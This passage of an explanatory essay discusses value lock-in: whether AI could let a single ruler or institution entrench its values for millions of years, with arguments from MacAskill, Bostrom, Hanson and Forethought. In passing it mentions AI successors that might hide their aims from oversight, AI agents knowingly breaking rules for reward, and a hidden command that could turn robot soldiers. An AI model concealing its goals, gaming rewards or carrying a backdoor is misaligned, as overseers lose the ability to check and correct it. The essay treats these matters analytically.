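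The argument depends most on alignment once AI systems start carrying out the stored values. An AI that governs has to keep learning, and learning changes its parameters. MacAskill, who retells the argument, suggests periodically reloading the original AI to check whether its successors still have the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant. The original would have to judge successors that knew far more than it did and might hide their aims. So the winner would need a way to read an AI's goals directly from its parameters, or alignment that held in situations nobody had foreseen. AI agents in 2026 still sometimes knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, so their developers were far from having either.

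To prevent revolts, every police and military AI would obey the constitution and stop anyone from building one that didn't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that regimes struggle to keep human supporters loyal, and that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI. Copies of the AIs at different sites would protect against natural disasters. If each of five sites had an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, and workers quickly rebuilt any lost site, all five would be destroyed in the same year about once in 10 billion years. Copies would protect much less against revolt, because they would all have the same flaws. A hidden command that turned one robot soldier against the regime might turn all of them, so alignment would have to succeed in every armed system.

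Even with perfect alignment, the winner can keep out a stronger outsider only if it dominates every other state or has defences that nobody can break. It might also have to deal with aliens eventually. Robin Hanson expects competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years (*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*). If he is right, an institution could last for millions of years but probably not for trillions.

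### Lasting effects with and without a single ruler

MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. He thinks events this century could have such effects because several causes of upheaval may end. These causes include death, people's limited control over what their children value, and the tendency of institutions to drift from their founders' wishes. New inventions have also kept shifting power, but that would stop once people had invented nearly everything possible. He estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

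Only some of his routes to permanence run through one dominant actor:

| Route | What would last | Does it need one dominant actor? |
|---|---|---|
| AI enforces a constitution for the whole world | The constitution | Yes |
| One person rules the world | The dictator's power and values | Yes |
| AI enforces one country's constitution | That country's system | No, but the country has to stay independent |
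| AI enforces a treaty | The terms of the treaty | No |
| People in power stop ageing | Their values | No |
| People design their children and their AI | The moral views of the designers' time | No |
| People edit their own minds | Beliefs they choose to make unshakeable | No |
| Defence becomes much easier than attack | The existing division of territory | No, and it could prevent one from emerging |

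MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or coalition far more powerful than the others, so all the doubts about a runaway lead also apply to his case for the first two routes. The other routes could work in a world with many powers. For instance, two states could have AI enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's police and military AI would obey it. A follower could also use AI to commit itself irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if doing so would cause it great harm. This commitment would help it stay independent of the leader.

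These routes could still make the leader's influence permanent. For instance, if star systems were easy to defend, a leader could keep its share of them indefinitely, even if it could never overrule the other owners. That outcome would fit the weak version of the claim.

A ruler does not need all the technology for lasting control at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40, with each period doubling in length. If the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in the first period and this risk halves in each later period, its chance of never falling is about 81 percent. If the risk is instead 10 percent in every period, its chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, is about 17 percent. By comparison, a government with a 10 percent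 chance of falling every decade has about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

The first step could look like an ordinary emergency measure. A government that introduced mass surveillance to find engineered viruses could also use it to find its opponents, and could keep doing so after the emergency ended.

### Whether the old causes of change would still operate

No past empire came close to lasting a million years. After unifying China in 221 BC, the First Emperor declared that his dynasty would rule for ten thousand generations. He died in 210 BC, court officials forged an order that changed the succession, and rebels soon overthrew the dynasty. AI could have removed each of these causes. An emperor who didn't age would need no heir, a secure record of his wishes would expose the forgery, and robot soldiers wouldn't join the rebels. But many other empires fell to stronger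 neighbours, and AI removes that cause only if the winner is already dominant.

MacAskill replies to the argument from history with the analogy of a roulette ball, which moves wildly but always settles in one slot. His 2022 book compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, says it is contentious that history follows this pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity. Friction stops a roulette ball, and glass hardens as it loses heat. No similar process has obviously been slowing social change, which in many ways has sped up over the last few centuries. MacAskill's case therefore depends on what new technologies would do, and the historical record can't confirm it.

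Successors have often abandoned their predecessors' plans. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and giving every place in the Politburo, the army and the police to a copy. That would end generational change, but not necessarily disputes over power. Stalin had many of his own colleagues shot, and each copy would know that the others could do the same. A ruler might do better with AI officials that had no interest in their own rank, if developers could reliably make them. The ruler could also design citizens who sincerely supported the regime and so needed little surveillance.

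Hanson doubts that immortality would stop values from drifting. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet it changes and stops working properly. One reply is that old software usually fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, while the file remains intact. A world ruler could slow those changes by restricting new technology, but would give up the technology's benefits.

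Even a rule preserved exactly has to be applied to new cases. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, but it doesn't mention air travel. A stored copy of the original AI could keep answering questions about new cases for as long as someone reloaded it. Two copies that had seen different evidence might still give different answers, so storing the AI exactly wouldn't settle every later decision.

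AI could also slow changes in values without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how norms develop in a population that often uses AI. They warn that norms could become locked in if developers align AI to fixed values. A leading actor whose AI advised billions of people might therefore have a lasting effect on their morals, even if it had no power over any foreign government.

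Distance is one obstacle that AI can't remove. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a ruler on one side would wait about 200,000 years for a reply from the other. The ruler could instead send a copy of the constitution and its AI enforcer with every group of settlers. But if a million settlements each had a one in a million chance of breaking away in a given year, about one would do so every year. Whether the rebels spread would depend on their ability to capture well-defended star systems.

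A winner might also choose to leave questions open. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on their values, but he thinks reflection would be less likely because a dictator would never have to hear opposing arguments. An ageless ruler would also give up far more by retiring, and might feel a duty to stay in case a worse ruler came next. Such a ruler could see a reason to stay in the example of the Roman emperor Diocletian, who retired in AD 305 after 20 years in power and whose successors were fighting one another within two years.

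### Whether a single ruler would be a safeguard or a disaster

The case for a single decision-maker is strongest if many different actors could each destroy civilisation. Suppose 20 states have a weapon that could kill everyone, and each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of using it or letting it escape. The chance of catastrophe within a century is about 86 percent, compared with about 10 percent if only one state has the weapon. In February 2026 MacAskill told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that wanting a very small number of actors, or even one, to guide the world through such a period is "not an insane view", although he disagrees with it.

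A single decision-maker, or singleton, need not be a dictator. Bostrom observes that a singleton could contain many independent people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He adds that if people set up a singleton before anyone gained a decisive lead, they might share the benefits more fairly than a winner would.

Opponents reply that preventing extinction isn't enough if the survivors live under a cruel or mistaken ruler. Bostrom himself warns that if a singleton fails, there is no alternative to fall back on. MacAskill thinks any single actor would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflecting on them. He expects the people most likely to gain total power to be worse than average, and gives Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, lists a global takeover by people who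 use AI to seize power illegitimately among the worst catastrophes, and explicitly includes a takeover by Anthropic.

Someone who believes the strong version can object that if one actor is going to take over anyway, a responsible developer that refuses will leave the world to a worse actor. The objection is only as strong as the evidence that a single winner is unavoidable. Every contender could also make the same objection, since each can consider itself the responsible one.

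Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a tentative economic reason to spread power widely. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose 1,000 people have $1,000 each, and each values a dollar spent on ending poverty, whoever spends it, as much as a cent spent on themselves. Acting alone, each would spend everything on themselves. If they all agreed to spend their money on ending poverty, each would give up $1,000 of private goods for a result they value at $10,000. A ruler with the same preferences and the whole $1 million would have nobody to make this deal with, and would spend it all on private goods.

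The example assumes that private spending never becomes less valuable. But a ruler who owned most of the Sun's energy would soon run out of personal uses for it, and might then end poverty with almost no sacrifice. Dividing power is also risky. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups with different values might threaten to create what their opponents most want to avoid. If some carried out their threats, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing. A single ruler would face no such threats from outside, but could still do terrible things unprovoked.

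### How a winner could hold back

Some proposals aim to prevent any single country from holding the power. MacAskill prefers a project run by several democracies to an American one, because any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence. If five democracies each had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about 0.03 percent. The real chance would be higher, since their leaders would have similar AI and similar temptations. But the members would have good reason to train their shared AI not to help anyone stage a coup in any of their countries. MacAskill acknowledges a "huge tension" between such a project and his wish to avoid concentrated power, because the project might have to remove its competitors to stay ahead.

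A leader could also offer to share what it wins. Forethought suggests that China might let the United States alone develop superintelligence in return for a share of the power and benefits and a guarantee of its own sovereignty. A dominant winner could break such a promise. An AI-enforced treaty might hold the winner to it, but would also bind later generations who had no say in it, unless the treaty had an end date.

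Forethought wants new laws and institutions to expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Twenty years might be far too long during an intelligence explosion, so laws and institutions could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Forethought thinks temporary rules make the most sense where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space.

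In his 2022 book, MacAskill goes further and imagines a "long reflection", in which people would spend centuries debating what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. Waiting would sacrifice very little of the long-term future, since a century is one ten-millionth of a billion years. But someone would have to stop impatient groups from settling space or locking in their values in the meantime. Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to do this could itself cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. MacAskill recognises part of this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox": people may have to lock in some institutions to avoid locking in everything else.

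A winner that wanted to keep its promise to hold back would therefore also have to limit its control over the later decision. A vote every 20 years would give little protection if the government could train the AI systems that advised the voters or design the voters themselves.
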